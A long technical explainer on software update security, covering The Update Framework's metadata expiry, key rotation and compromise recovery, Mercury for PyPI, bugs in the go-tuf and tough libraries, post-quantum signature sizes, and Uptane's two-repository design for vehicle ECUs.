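| The network, the timestamp key and the snapshot key | 360 days | 30 days |

At Thomson Reuters, where both of those keys are online, the last row is the one to worry about.

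Short lifetimes require more signing work and cause false alarms. If a file lasts L days and the signer replaces it every R days, the signer can be out of action for L − R days before clients start to see expired files. A 24-hour timestamp file with a signing job that runs once a day leaves no slack, so any delay would look like an attack to every client. Running the job every hour gives 23 hours of slack but requires 8,760 signatures a year. That takes almost no computing, but someone has to be available to repair the signer, even on a Sunday. Thomson Reuters allowed more time, with its timestamp file due for replacement from 10 June, six days before it expired, and 60 days for its human signers to renew the root and targets files.

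The targets file is more of a burden because people usually sign it with offline keys. Keyholders might renew it every three weeks, about 17 times a year, to stay within Morphir's 30-day limit with some slack. If three of five keyholders had to sign each time, that would take about 52 signatures a year, even with nothing new to release. Thomson Reuters needs one person to sign roughly once a year, but accepts a freeze of up to a year if its online keys are stolen.

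Making renewal easy can undo the separation between keys. In Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Updating The Update Framework metadata files*, the operator extracts the signing keys from a stored secret and renews the timestamp, snapshot and targets files with a single command. This is convenient, but anyone who can read that secret gets the keys for all three roles, which is enough to send out malicious updates.

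Applications also need to handle expired metadata sensibly, since the cause will often be a broken signing job. Under Morphir's rules, expired metadata prevents new installations but never stops an installed program from running, unless the client has already learned that the maker revoked that release. A door lock should follow the same rule, so that it still opens the door when its metadata expires. Morphir also gives expired metadata, rollback and bad signatures separate error codes, which is worth copying because a falling version number, unlike expired metadata, rarely has an innocent explanation.

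A client can also freeze itself by checking for new metadata too rarely. According to a GitHub issue, an older Sigstore client refreshed its metadata only if a user forced it to or its timestamp file had expired. It could therefore miss a change to the trusted keys until that file expired. One participant in a related GitHub discussion agreed that this was "effectively a 'freeze attack'". An expiry date limits how long a client may rely on a file, but it is a poor guide to when the client should check for a new one.

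### The clock

All of these limits depend on the client having the correct time. If the lock's clock stops, its timestamp file never expires and the attacker can replay it forever. Cheap devices often have no battery for the clock, so after a power cut they restart at some date in the past and then get the time from the network, where the attacker may be able to falsify it. If the clock runs far ahead, every file seems to have expired and the device rejects all updates.

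The Update Framework's specification lists wrong clocks as an open question. It suggests that clients may need a setting for users who know their clock is wrong. This would stop the false alarms but presumably also remove the protection. Uptane once included a dedicated time server, but version 2.0.0 removed it and lets implementers choose any secure and reliable source of time (Uptane, 2022).

A signed message from a time server helps only if it is tied to the device's current request, since an attacker can replay an old signed time as easily as an old timestamp file. A device can also store the latest time it has seen and reject any earlier one, but this doesn't help if the clock has stopped. Rollback protection still works when the device's date is wrong or unknown, because comparing versions doesn't require a clock.

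### Packages the user has not yet installed

The lock needs only a few programs, and its stored metadata covers them all. A Python user is harder to protect, because PyPI offers tens of thousands of projects and the user has installed only a handful. A package manager can easily refuse to replace an installed package with an older one. But if the user installs Bcrypt, a library for protecting passwords, for the first time in June, nothing on their disk shows which version was current in May, so an attacker who has taken over the repository can supply an old, vulnerable version that the developer genuinely signed.

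The older TUF design dealt with this by having each client download the metadata of every project, wanted or not. Kuppusamy and colleagues designed Mercury to give the same protection for much less data. In Mercury, the repository signs a single snapshot file that lists a version number for every project's metadata file. When the user asks for Django, a popular web framework, the client takes these steps:

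1. It downloads the changes to the list since its last visit.
2. For every project on the list, it checks that the new number, b, is at least as high as the old number, a.
3. It downloads the metadata file for Django alone and checks that the version number inside, c, equals b.

The assumed attacker has the repository's online keys but not the developers' offline keys. If the attacker lowers Bcrypt's number on the list, the client detects that b is less than a, even if the user has never installed Bcrypt. If the attacker leaves the number alone and serves an older metadata file, the client detects that c is less than b. The attacker can also raise b so far that no genuine file matches it, which is a fast-forward attack. Kuppusamy and colleagues consider this attack less serious because it only blocks installation, which an attacker who controls the repository could also do by serving nothing.

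They calculated how much metadata a client would download under each design, using the same month of PyPI requests that *Diplomat* had used. The log contained 69.9 million requests from 1.18 million users, counting each internet address as one user, and the average download was 660 KB. They generated 10,981 successive releases of the repository's metadata, starting with its state at the beginning of the month and adding one each time a developer created or updated a project.

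| Design | First visit | Return after a month | Protects packages not yet installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signing by developers | 0.6 KB | 0.02 KB | No |
| Mercury | 319 KB | 23 KB | Yes |
| Mercury with hashes | 2.4 MB | 156 KB | Yes |
| Older TUF design | 20 MB | 2.1 MB | Yes |

A first visit under the older design thus required metadata about thirty times the size of the average package, and a month's updates required three times the package size. Mercury cut these to 48% and 3.5% of the package size. Most of the saving comes from letting the repository sign all the version numbers together. Kuppusamy and colleagues also calculated the metadata size for a design in which each developer signed a file containing only a version number. A first visit still required 7.6 MB, because it included a separate signature for each of nearly 60,000 projects and signatures do not compress.

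First visits are more common than one might expect because many companies build and test their software on fresh virtual machines, which start with no stored metadata and must download all of it each time. If every address in the log had belonged to a new user, those users would have downloaded 0.4 TB of metadata under Mercury, or 23.9 TB under the older design, on top of 2.2 TB of packages.

The row with hashes matters for anyone who wants the stronger protection against stolen targets keys described earlier. A lock maker with a few targets files can add hashes with very little overhead. On a repository the size of PyPI, hashes add about seven times as much overhead as plain version numbers, so the operator has to weigh that against the extra protection.

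These figures measure bandwidth in a simulation, not Mercury's resistance to attack. The bandwidth used on a first visit also grows in proportion to the number of projects. Kuppusamy and colleagues expected it to exceed that of the average package once PyPI had more than four times as many projects, but scaling their own 48% figure proportionally puts that point at just over twice as many.

TUF clients reject a snapshot file that omits any targets file they have seen listed before. If clients instead discarded their record of a missing project, an attacker with the repository's keys could remove Bcrypt at version 40 in one snapshot file and restore it at an older version in the next, and the client would have no earlier version number to compare with the restored one. An administrator who withdraws a delegation can drop it from the targets file, but must leave the old entry in the snapshot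 file or clients will reject the update.

Mercury cannot protect users from the rollback of a release their client has no record of. Suppose a user last contacted PyPI on 1 May, a developer fixed a serious flaw on 10 May, and an attacker took over the repository on 15 May. When the user returns on 20 May, the attacker can present the list as it stood on 1 May. No version number in it is lower than before, so the client accepts it. New users and fresh virtual machines have no earlier list to compare against. Their package manager can come with a recent copy, but they remain exposed to rollbacks of anything released after that copy was made.

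Kuppusamy and colleagues proposed a partial remedy, in which administrators would sign a copy of the list with offline keys at least once a month. A returning client would fetch that copy first and refuse anything older. None of the projects that used Mercury in production adopted this remedy. They thought the extra offline keys were too much work, and some worried that if an administrator missed a deadline, users would think they were under attack.

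### Flaws in the libraries

According to the vulnerability database Vulners, the go-tuf client ignored the metadata it had stored and compared each new version number with zero, so the version check always passed. A lock using go-tuf that held timestamp 120 would have accepted timestamp 118, or any other older one that had not expired. An attacker needed only old files and a position on the network, not keys. The flaw, CVE-2022-29173, scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity, and version 0.3.0 fixed it. A test can catch this mistake only if it runs two updates in a row, with the second older than the first, because a new client has no stored version to compare with.

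The same versions of go-tuf saved timestamp and snapshot files as trusted before checking the versions of the files they listed. AWS's library, tough, had a similar fault. GitLab's *CVE-2025-2888* (2025) describes how tough saved a new timestamp file before checking whether it listed an older snapshot. Suppose a thief with the timestamp key signs a timestamp 500 that lists snapshot 80. The client correctly rejects it but has already stored the number 500, so it then rejects the genuine timestamp 121 as too old. AWS's *Issue with tough, versions prior to 0.20.0 (Multiple CVEs)* (2025) confirms that the client could then refuse valid updates. Version 0.20.0 fixed this and other errors, including a missing check on the root file's version number and undetected rollbacks in delegated roles.

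Another flaw in go-tuf let an attacker crash the client before it checked any signatures. A timestamp file contains its own signatures, so the client has to read the file before it can verify them, and no earlier file supplies a hash to check first. Debian's *CVE-2026-23991* says that versions from 2.0.0 until 2.3.1 crashed on any file that was valid JSON, a common text format, but not properly formed TUF metadata. Anyone who controlled a mirror or a cache could send such a file. Docker's *CVE-2026-23991* attributes the crash to a function that did not properly check the type of untrusted data, and warns that a long-running service could crash, restart and crash again.

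Debian classed this as a minor issue, and an attacker in that position could have blocked updates anyway. But TUF relies on the client to detect and report that it cannot update, which a crashed client cannot do. If the update client is part of a larger program, such as the one that opens the door, the crash stops that program too. Running the client as a separate process would prevent its crash from stopping the larger program.

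## Replacing keys and recovering after a compromise

All of the client's checks depend on the keys in its root file. A door lock may stay in use for fifteen years, during which its maker will have to replace some of those keys because keyholders leave, hardware tokens fail or keys are stolen. The maker replaces them by signing a new root file, which the lock must verify before accepting.

### The chain of root files

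A lock that trusts version N of the root file will accept only version N + 1 next. That file needs signatures from a threshold of the keys listed in version N and from a threshold of the keys it lists itself. The lock saves it, requests version N + 2, and continues until the repository has no newer version. A lock that has been offline for years must check every version it missed in order, so the repository has to keep them all.

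In an example from The Update Framework's specification, version 1 of the root metadata file has a threshold of 2 and version 2 has a threshold of 3. Version 2 then needs signatures from at least two of the keys in version 1 and at least three of the keys in version 2. A key that appears in both versions counts towards both thresholds. If version 1 lists keys A, B and C, and version 2 drops A and adds D and E, signatures from B, C and D are enough.

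| Who signed version 2 | Keys from version 1 (2 needed) | Keys from version 2 (3 needed) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, C, D | 2 | 3 | Accept |
| A, B, D, E | 2 | 3 | Accept |
| A, B, D | 2 | 2 | Reject |
| C, D, E | 1 | 3 | Reject |

If the two files had no keys in common, version 2 would need five signatures.

A threshold of the old keys must sign version 2 so that outsiders can't appoint themselves. A threshold of the new keys must sign it too, mostly to protect the maker from its own mistakes. If version 2 listed keys that nobody could use, perhaps because of a faulty batch of tokens, nobody could sign version 3 and the lock could never change its root keys again. The new keyholders' signatures on version 2 prove that enough of their keys work.

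TUF's own Python library did not check the new threshold until version 0.14.0. The TUF project discovered the omission while investigating a worse flaw that let versions before 0.12 trust a root file that had already failed verification. An attacker able to answer the client's requests could serve a series of root files ending in a badly signed one, and so control the client's later updates. A test for this flaw must run the client twice, first to check that it rejects the bad file and then to check that it starts again from the last good one.

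Clients also limit how many root files they accept in one cycle. Morphir stops after 32 and asks the user to retry. The Python library defaults to 256, according to The Update Framework's *Configuration*. A client that stops early keeps its progress because it saves each root file as it accepts it.

### Retired keys

The chain is safe as long as no attacker ever controls a threshold of the keys for any root version that some device may still trust as its newest. Protecting only the current keys is therefore not enough.

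Suppose a lock leaves the factory in 2026 with version 1 of the root file, which requires signatures from three of five keys, and sits in a warehouse until 2031. By then the maker has reached version 6 and retired all five original keys. A thief who finds three of them can sign a false version 2 that lists the thief's own keys and expires in 2040. If the thief can answer the lock's first update request, the lock will accept this file, because it has the next version number, meets the signature thresholds set by both version 1 and the false file, and has not expired. Version 1 expired long ago, but the lock ignores the expiry date of the root file it starts from. The lock will then reject the maker's genuine root files, which lack the thief's signatures. Locks that have already moved to the genuine version 2 are safe, because they won't accept another file with that number.

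Separate thefts can also add up. Say version 1 lists keys A to E, with a threshold of three. A thief steals E, and the maker issues version 2, which replaces E with F. Some years later, the same thief steals C and D. The thief now has enough keys to meet the threshold in version 1, but only two of the keys in version 2. Any lock still on version 1 is therefore exposed, even though the maker promptly replaced E.

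To guard against both attacks, it is better to destroy retired private keys once the next root file is complete. The keys are no longer needed because the old files already carry their signatures. The maker can also install the newest root file in each production batch, so that fewer old versions matter. Clients could instead prevent both attacks by refusing to start from an expired root file, but then any device that stayed off for longer than the file's lifetime could never update again, and those devices usually need updates most.

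### Recovery, from a lost key to a stolen root

If one of five root keyholders loses a token, three of the others sign a new root file that drops the lost key and adds a replacement. Their signatures meet the thresholds of both the old and new root files, but the new keyholder should also sign to show that the replacement works. The procedure is the same for a stolen key, and the maker should treat a missing token as stolen because someone else may have it. A project that requires both of two keys cannot recover this way, since losing one leaves it unable to sign a new root file.

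If someone steals an online key, the maker first has to get the intruder off the signing machine, or the intruder will steal the replacement key too. The maker then creates new timestamp and snapshot keys on a clean machine, the root keyholders sign a root file that lists them, and the automated signer uses them to issue new files. Clients with the new root file reject anything signed with the stolen key. If the attacker withholds the new root file from a client, that client remains exposed until its old root file expires, so the maker should practise gathering root signatures quickly.

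When a targets key is replaced, the keyholders also have to sign the current list of updates again. The manual page *fioctl keys tuf updates rotate-offline-key*, for Foundries.io's device-management service, describes how the service re-signs the production lists affected by the change. The service does not allow replacing the key during an active "wave", its term for a staged rollout. If a supplier's delegated key is lost, the maker only has to change the delegation, without involving the root keyholders.

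An intruder who takes over the whole repository has the online keys and may have altered any file. Kuppusamy and colleagues recommend restoring the packages and their metadata from an offline backup, to a point that administrators can verify was before the break-in. The root keyholders then replace the online keys. Files that developers signed with their own offline keys are still trustworthy, but developers may have to republish anything they released after the backup.

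Recovery also uses bandwidth. With Mercury, the compact design for large repositories, each returning PyPI client would download 320 KB of metadata, about half the size of an average package. This is almost exactly as much as on a first visit, because the client has discarded its old list and must download the whole list again. Under the older TUF design, each client would download 2.3 MB to recover, far less than the 20 MB needed on a first visit, because the developers' signed files remain valid and clients can keep them.

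None of these procedures works if the thief has enough root keys to meet the signing threshold. The thief can then sign a version N + 1 of the root metadata that is just as valid as the maker's, and each device will keep whichever arrives first. The thief could also send any proof of identity that the maker could send through the framework. The maker therefore needs a way to reach the devices that does not depend on the stolen keys, such as a service visit or a fresh installation over a cable.

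Under Morphir's rules, the command-line program comes with the official root file built in, but an administrator can install a different one, and a user can import one after inspecting it. Morphir identifies a repository by a hash of its first root file, so replacing that file creates a new repository that somebody has to choose to trust.

The outside channel has to be separate from the update repository. If the lock's update client gets its own updates from that repository, the thief can forge a new client and root file as they can any other update. Even a separate channel doesn't help a small controller with its keys in read-only memory, and the owner has to replace the controller. A maker that loses a threshold of root keys in a fire rather than a theft needs the same outside channel but has more time, since its devices keep accepting updates until their root file expires.

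### Fast-forward attacks and the reset

Version numbers can cause trouble even after the maker has replaced a stolen key. If a thief has used the timestamp key for a fast-forward attack, a lock may have stored the version number 4,000,000,000 and will reject the maker's genuine timestamp 121. The stored number keeps blocking updates after the maker evicts the attacker, whereas an attacker who serves nothing can block them only until the eviction.

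The maker could continue from 4,000,000,001 if it knew the highest number any lock had received and the thief had not already used the largest number the software can store. Under the specification's more general remedy, the client deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files when a new root file changes the timestamp or snapshot keys. It then accepts the next valid files whatever their numbers, because the old numbers were signed with keys that are no longer trusted.

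Changing a delegated key does not trigger this reset. If a thief uses the radio supplier's key to publish a list numbered 4,000,000,000, the repository's automated signer will include that number in the next snapshot file, and locks will store it. The supplier then gets a new key and returns to number 12. A lock checks the numbers in the snapshot file before it reads any delegation, so it detects the lower number and rejects the whole snapshot, including updates to the main program. The root keyholders then have to change the snapshot key as well, unless the supplier can continue from the thief's number.

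Operators also use the reset to remove unwanted entries from the snapshot file, since clients would otherwise reject the removal. Sigstore's snapshot file had an entry left over from an early version of its software. In the GitHub thread *Snapshot contains root*, a participant explained that the way to remove it was to change the snapshot keys at the same time.

A reset requires a threshold of root keys, and anyone who holds that many can already install whatever they like. An improver that could get a new root file approved would gain both the new keys and the reset. A thief who waits for a genuine reset is a more realistic danger, because the lock then briefly has no stored snapshot to compare with the next one.

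If the maker replaces only the timestamp key, old snapshot files still have valid signatures. A thief who steals the new timestamp key can then sign a timestamp that lists snapshot 60. Before the replacement, the lock would have refused any snapshot below 88, but now it accepts snapshot 60 if that file has not expired. Replacing both keys together prevents this, because the lock then rejects the signature on every old snapshot.

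An attacker who steals both new keys can still sign a fresh snapshot that lists any old targets file that has not expired. At Thomson Reuters, where targets files expire after about a year, the attacker could offer updates from many months ago. The easiest way to steal both keys is to keep access to the server during the replacement, so the operator has to remove the attacker before issuing new keys.

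A cautious client could remember the newest targets version it has accepted and keep it as a minimum even after a reset, dropping it only if the new root file also replaced the targets keys. The specification's general rule against replacing any metadata file with a lower-numbered one supports this. But its step-by-step checks compare the targets version only with the one listed in the snapshot file, so a client that follows just those steps has no such minimum. If a maker's clients do enforce a minimum, the maker must give restored targets files higher version numbers when recovering from a backup.

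A draft change from March 2026 would tie new timestamp keys to every new root file. This would make resets routine, and clients would discard their stored snapshot at each one.

### When a signature algorithm breaks

Thresholds rely on an attacker having to steal keys one by one. If someone finds a practical way to forge signatures made with Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm and the only one Morphir's rules currently allow, they compromise every Ed25519 key at once. They need only the public keys, which the root files list. Destroying retired private keys doesn't help, because the repository must keep the old root files online, and those contain the matching public keys. The maker is in the same position as if a thief had stolen a threshold of root keys from every version it ever issued. The maker can therefore safely use the framework to move to a new algorithm only if it finishes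 before the old one is broken.

A large enough quantum computer could break the signature algorithms that most update systems use. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) explains how this threat differs from the one to encryption, where an attacker can record messages now and decrypt them later. With signatures, the attacker impersonates a signer whose public key someone still trusts. A lock that has switched to quantum-resistant keys is therefore safe from forgeries made with the old ones, but a lock still in the warehouse is at risk because it trusts the old keys.

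ML-DSA is the leading post-quantum signature algorithm, designed to withstand quantum computers. The US standards agency NIST published it in August 2024. TUF has always let adopters use any signature scheme, but its specification defines only three, all older, so two libraries could add ML-DSA in incompatible ways. TAP 21, a TUF proposal in active draft in May 2026, would define a standard ML-DSA key type. Signers would hash the metadata first and sign the hash, so that hardware security modules could sign large files.

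Clients need ML-DSA support before the repository switches to an ML-DSA root file. A client checks for a new root file before anything else, and without ML-DSA support it cannot confirm that the signatures meet the file's own threshold. It then stops before reaching the update that would have added the support. Sigstore had a milder version of this problem when it planned a root file in a newer TUF format. The file made no functional changes, but Sigstore warned that releases of its Cosign tool before 2.2.0 would not work with it.

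The lock maker should therefore first send out a client that can verify ML-DSA signatures, as an ordinary update signed with the old keys, and publish the new root file only after most locks have installed the client. For locks that come out of storage later, the maker can leave the old repository running at its old address, with the new client as its only content, as long as the old signature algorithm remains secure.

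Mixing algorithms gives some protection if either of them fails. TUF treats a role's keys as interchangeable, so it cannot directly require one signature of each type. But if a root file lists three Ed25519 keys and three ML-DSA keys with a threshold of 4, any valid set of signatures must include both types. An attacker who can forge all the Ed25519 signatures still needs to steal one ML-DSA key. With a threshold of 5, the attacker would need to steal two, but the maker could lose only one of its six keys and still reach the threshold.

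Supporting several algorithms creates another risk. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* describes how some libraries for web login tokens let each token specify its own algorithm and accepted "none", so anyone could forge a token. Sigstore now allows only fixed combinations of algorithms, chosen by configuration. TUF avoids the problem similarly: a signature includes the key's identifier but not its algorithm, which the root file or delegation specifies. A client should treat a signature as missing if it doesn't support the algorithm.

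### Sigstore's plans

Sigstore (2025) chose ML-DSA over SLH-DSA, another new standard, because ML-DSA's signatures are smaller. The project decided to let users experiment with ML-DSA keys first, and to wait until the Go programming language had a well-tested implementation before converting its public services. Some of its users face deadlines under US government policy, which requires quantum-resistant algorithms in new products it covers from 1 January 2027 and in all protocols by the end of 2031.

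Sigstore issues short-lived certificates to people who sign software and records the signatures in a public log. Conner's *Quantum Proofing Sigstore* compares three ways of protecting the certificates and log against quantum computers. The simplest adds a post-quantum signature to the log, which would expose a forged certificate but not prevent one. It increases the proof that accompanies each signed file from about 6.5 KB to 16.9 KB. Adding post-quantum keys and signatures to every certificate increases the proof to 43.6 KB, though old clients can ignore the additions. Batching certificates under one shared signature keeps the proof to 15.1 KB, but every client has to change. Conner leaves open which of these Sigstore should adopt. Blauzvern's *Simplicity through Transparency* presents a more thorough redesign built around the log, in which a client needs little more than the log's signed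 summary of its contents.

Sigstore's clients get the log's public key through TUF, so these measures don't help if an attacker can forge TUF's root file and substitute a different log key. In 2025 Sigstore still listed how to sign that material as an open question.

### Fitting the new signatures into the client's limits

An ML-DSA-65 public key (65 denotes the middle of three security levels) is 1,952 bytes and a signature is 3,309 bytes. If the lock maker already uses ML-DSA-65 with a threshold of three out of five and replaces all five root keys, the new root file lists five keys and carries six signatures, three from the old keyholders and three from the new. TUF's standard format encodes signatures in hexadecimal, which doubles their length, and the figures below assume the same for keys.

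| | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| Five public keys | 160 bytes | 9,760 bytes |
| Six signatures | 384 bytes | 19,854 bytes |
| Total | 544 bytes | 29,614 bytes |
| Total in hexadecimal | 1,088 bytes | 59,228 bytes |

The specification gives "tens of kilobytes" as an example of a download limit for root files. Morphir's limit of 64 KiB would leave about 6,300 bytes for everything else. Each additional ML-DSA-65 key takes 3,904 bytes in hexadecimal, so a timestamp key and a snapshot key of that type would exceed the limit even without the targets keys. A lock that reaches its limit abandons the download and can never move past that root version.

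The maker may not reach the limit when migrating from Ed25519 to ML-DSA-65, because the three old signatures are still small and the root keys and signatures take up only about 40 kB. It could discover the limit years later, when it first replaces all the new keys at once. Replacing no more than two keys at a time avoids this peak in size, because the three remaining keyholders can meet both thresholds with three signatures.

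A higher limit is the better solution, but the maker has to distribute it while root files are still small. The Python library's default of 512,000 bytes leaves plenty of room. Docs.rs' *Struct tough::Limits*, the documentation for AWS's library, advises choosing a limit that will accommodate future changes in key management. The Python library also limits timestamp files to 16,384 bytes, enough for two ML-DSA-65 signatures in hexadecimal but not three. A lock that downloads a new timestamp every hour would receive about 58 MB of ML-DSA-65 signatures a year, compared with 1.1 MB for Ed25519, which matters for a battery-powered device on a slow connection.

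In *State Machine Model for The Update Framework (TUF)*, Romansky, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2025) present a Python program that estimates how many bytes of keys and signatures a client downloads over a device's lifetime and how much computation it needs to check them. The program takes a list of roles, an update schedule and the properties of each signature algorithm, then steps through the schedule and adds up both quantities. They publish the program but no results from it, so their work does not yet show which algorithm suits which device.

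The program was built mainly to study stateful hash-based signatures, a post-quantum type in which each key can sign only a fixed number of times. If a timestamp key could sign 1,024 times and signed every hour, it would run out after 43 days. The root keyholders would have to approve a new one eight or nine times a year, and each change would make clients discard their stored snapshot. The program replaces a root key only after the key has used its last signature, but a real root key must save one signature to approve its successor.

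Stateful keys also complicate recovery from a break-in. Each consists of many one-time keys, and using one of them twice can let an attacker forge signatures. A backup may not include a record of the most recently used keys, so a signing machine restored from it could reuse them. Sigstore considers these schemes very difficult to implement safely and says the earlier official advice to adopt them has been superseded.

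## How Uptane updates vehicles from two repositories

The door lock in the earlier examples gets all its software from one repository, and its maker offers every lock the same list. Two cars of the same model, however, may need different software for their many electronic control units (ECUs), the small computers that run parts such as the brakes and side mirrors. Uptane adapts TUF to cars by using two repositories. One lists the software that the carmaker has approved, and the other specifies which software each car should install. In the more secure of Uptane's two modes, an ECU installs only software listed in both.

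### Why TUF alone does not suit a car

ECUs vary widely in computing power, whereas TUF's designers assumed a client at least as powerful as a smartphone. Halder, Ghosal and Conti (2019), in *Secure OTA Software Updates in Connected Vehicles*, point out that an engine controller has little memory, while a controller for autonomous driving needs a lot. The inexpensive network that often connects door locks and windows carries at most 20 kilobits a second, so a one-megabyte update takes nearly seven minutes. Many ECUs have no reliable clock, and some have room for only one copy of their software.

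The carmaker also has to choose software for each car separately. Suppliers write much of it, some versions don't work together, and some owners have paid for extra features. *Uptane*, the 2016 paper by Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues that introduced the design, gives this job to a server that looks up each car's ECUs and signs fresh instructions for that car. The server needs an online key. If this were an ordinary targets key, an intruder who had it and the other online keys could send malware to every car.

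Attackers may also be inside the car's own network. Halder and colleagues note that researchers remotely stopped a Jeep Cherokee on a highway, after which Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles. An attacker who controls one ECU can send messages that appear to come from any other, so an ECU cannot trust an update just because it arrived over the internal network.

### Two repositories that must agree

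The **Image repository** holds software files, called images, and signed metadata about them. People run it, update it fairly rarely and should keep its keys offline. The **Director repository** is an automated service with online keys and a private database of every vehicle and its ECUs. Each repository has its own root, targets, snapshot and timestamp roles, with separate keys. The Image repository can delegate to suppliers, but the Director cannot delegate.

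Suppose a supplier finishes new software for a brake controller. The supplier signs metadata for the image and sends both to the carmaker. The carmaker adds them to the Image repository and records the image's dependencies and conflicts in the Director's database. The next time a car checks for updates, the Director signs a list that pairs the brake controller's serial number with the name, size and hash of the image it should install. An attacker can't replay this list to another car, because the serial numbers won't match. If the car has nothing to install, the list must name the vehicle instead, so that it can't be replayed to another car either.

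An intruder in the Director can therefore choose among the approved images but cannot add one. The Uptane standard recommends narrowing that choice with two extra entries for each image, which must be identical on both repositories. A hardware identifier specifies which ECU models can run the image, and a release counter increases with each new version of the software. The counter can stop the Director from ordering a downgrade because the Image repository's offline keys also sign it. TUF's version numbers don't provide this protection, since they count versions of a metadata file.

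Release counters make it harder to undo a bad release. If release 8 of the brake software is faulty, the Director can immediately stop telling cars to install it, but cars that already have it cannot go back to release 7. The carmaker has to republish the old code as release 9, with new offline signatures. If a carmaker leaves out release counters to avoid this work, an intruder in the Director can tell cars to install any old image that the Image repository still lists.

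### Full verification, step by step

Every car has at least one primary ECU, which fetches updates for the others. It must perform full verification:

1. It gets the current time from a secure source.
2. It checks the Director's root, timestamp, snapshot and targets files, much as a TUF client would. If the snapshot file hasn't changed or the Director has ordered nothing new, it stops here.
3. It checks that the Director's list contains no delegations, names no ECU twice and names only ECUs that are in this car.
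4. It checks the same four files from the Image repository.
5. For each image the Director has ordered, it finds the entry with the same filename on the Image repository, following delegations if necessary.
6. It checks that the two entries give the same length, hashes, hardware identifier and release counter.
7. It checks that the release counter is no lower than in the previous list.

The primary then downloads each image and compares its length and hashes with the Director's list. Before installing an image, the receiving ECU also checks that the hardware identifier matches its own model.

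When an Uptane client receives the same timestamp file again, it still checks the file's expiry date, whereas TUF's order of checks has the client stop before that step.

The release counter check also has a gap, because the standard only requires an ECU to compare the counter with the one in the previous list. Suppose the brake controller runs release 7. An intruder in the Director could first send a list that leaves out the brake controller, then one that orders release 6. Under the standard, an ECU that finds no entry for itself keeps its old list, but this rule appears only in a download step that ECUs with enough storage skip. An ECU that follows the text literally might then have no earlier counter to compare against, and so accept release 6. Implementers can prevent this by storing the counter of the installed image separately from the lists.

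### Partial verification

The other ECUs in a car are secondaries. They should perform full verification if they can, but the standard lets weaker ones perform partial verification. Such an ECU ignores the Image repository. It checks the time, verifies the signature, version number and expiry date of the Director's targets file, and then checks the image against the hash in that file.

A secondary that checks only the Director's targets metadata is safe as long as everything reaches it through an honest primary, because the primary has already compared the two repositories. But an attacker who has the Director's targets key and can send messages on the internal network can bypass the primary, and the secondary will then install whatever the attacker has signed.

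Partial verification also makes a stolen key hard to replace, because these ECUs don't process the root files that give other clients new keys. Uptane's deployment guidance says the carmaker should deliver new root metadata inside a software image, but also says that a partial-verification ECU has no truly secure way to stop trusting a key. The ECU checks that image with the old key, so a thief can install a different image first and keep control. An ECU with a little more computing power can check the Director's root file as well. This solves the replacement problem, but a thief with the old key can still install malware until the new key arrives.

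Kuppusamy and colleagues recommended full verification for safety-critical ECUs and allowed partial verification only on other ECUs. They also advised against remote updates for any ECU that can do neither. The current standard is less strict, since it allows partial verification on any secondary ECU, including a brake controller.

### What each ECU reports back

The Director needs a record of what the car is running before it can choose software. Each ECU writes a version report with the name, length and hashes of its installed image, its latest known time, any attack it has detected, and a number that changes every cycle. It signs the report with its own key. The primary collects the reports into a vehicle version manifest, signs the manifest and sends it to the Director.

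The manifest lets the Director detect failures that no single ECU could. If an attacker blocks the update to one ECU, or the car loses power halfway through, the Director can detect from the manifest that only some of the images arrived and instruct the car to install the missing ones. This works only if the Director has not been compromised, because an attacker who controls it can ignore the manifest.

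An ECU can sign its reports with an ordinary private key or with a symmetric key shared with the carmaker's server. Symmetric keys are faster, but the server must hold a usable copy of each one. Uptane's guidance suggests a separate key server that only checks reports and encrypts images, because a break-in on that server could force the carmaker to replace the keys in every vehicle.

Secondaries with room for only one image overwrite their old software as the new image arrives, so an attacker on the internal network can disable them by sending random data. The secondary detects the wrong hash but has no working software left to run. The 2016 paper recommended enough storage for a second image, or at least for the parts that change. The standard suggests keeping a backup elsewhere, such as on the primary. This doesn't help if the attacker controls the primary, so a brake controller should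 have its own second copy.

### Telling the time

Because many ECUs lack a reliable clock, the 2016 design had each one send a random number to a time server through the primary. The server signed the current time together with that number, so an attacker could not reuse an old response. Version 2.0.0 dropped the time server, so implementers must choose their own time source. Uptane's guidance recommends the Network Time Protocol with its security extension, permits the newer Roughtime protocol, and advises against GPS because attackers often fake civilian signals.

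ECUs reject any time earlier than the last one they accepted from the same key. An attacker who steals the time source's key therefore cannot turn an ECU's clock back, but can set it years ahead. All metadata then appears to have expired, and the ECU rejects the correct time as too early. To recover from this fast-forward attack, the carmaker lists a new time key in the root file, which makes the ECU reset its clock. TUF uses a similar remedy.

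Partial-verification ECUs get the time key from the Director's targets file, so anyone who can sign that file can also replace the key and control the ECU's clock. An ECU too weak to verify signed time messages has to rely on the primary for the time, so an attacker who controls the primary can hide new updates from it indefinitely.

### Attacks on a brake controller

The table below shows what a brake controller would install under different attacks. The results hold if the carmaker uses hardware identifiers and release counters, ECUs store the release counter of their installed image, and the supplier's keys and the Image repository's root and targets keys are offline.

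| What the attacker controls | Full verification | Partial verification |
|---|---|---|
| Director, with its online keys | Approved brake images, but none older than the installed one | The same, because the primary rejects anything else |
| Director, plus the primary or the car's internal network | Approved brake images, but none older than the installed one | Any software, including malware |
| Image repository, even with its offline keys | Only what the Director orders | Only what the Director orders |
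| Both repositories, without the offline keys | Approved brake images, but none older than the installed one | The same if the attacker is outside the car, otherwise any software |
| Both repositories, with the offline keys | Any software | Any software |
| Primary, without signing keys for either repository | Only what the Director orders and the Image repository lists | Only what the Director orders |

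In every row, the attacker can also block updates.

An attacker who compromises the Director can do harm without malware. Only the Director works out which images are compatible, so the attacker can order a new brake image while leaving the stability control on an old version that doesn't work with it. Full verification accepts both images because they are genuine and neither is a downgrade.

An attacker who takes over the Image repository gains much less. Even with the offline keys, they can only list malware that the Director never tells vehicles to install. This protection fails if the Director automatically tells vehicles to install every new image from the Image repository, because the attacker then gets both approvals without breaking into the Director. The carmaker should check each new image independently before adding it to the Director's database.

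Offline keys also limit the damage when an attacker compromises both servers. According to the 2016 analysis, an attacker who has the online keys and also steals one supplier's keys can install malware only on ECUs for which that supplier signs. For example, an attacker with the brake supplier's keys could install malware on the brake ECUs but not on another supplier's airbag controller.

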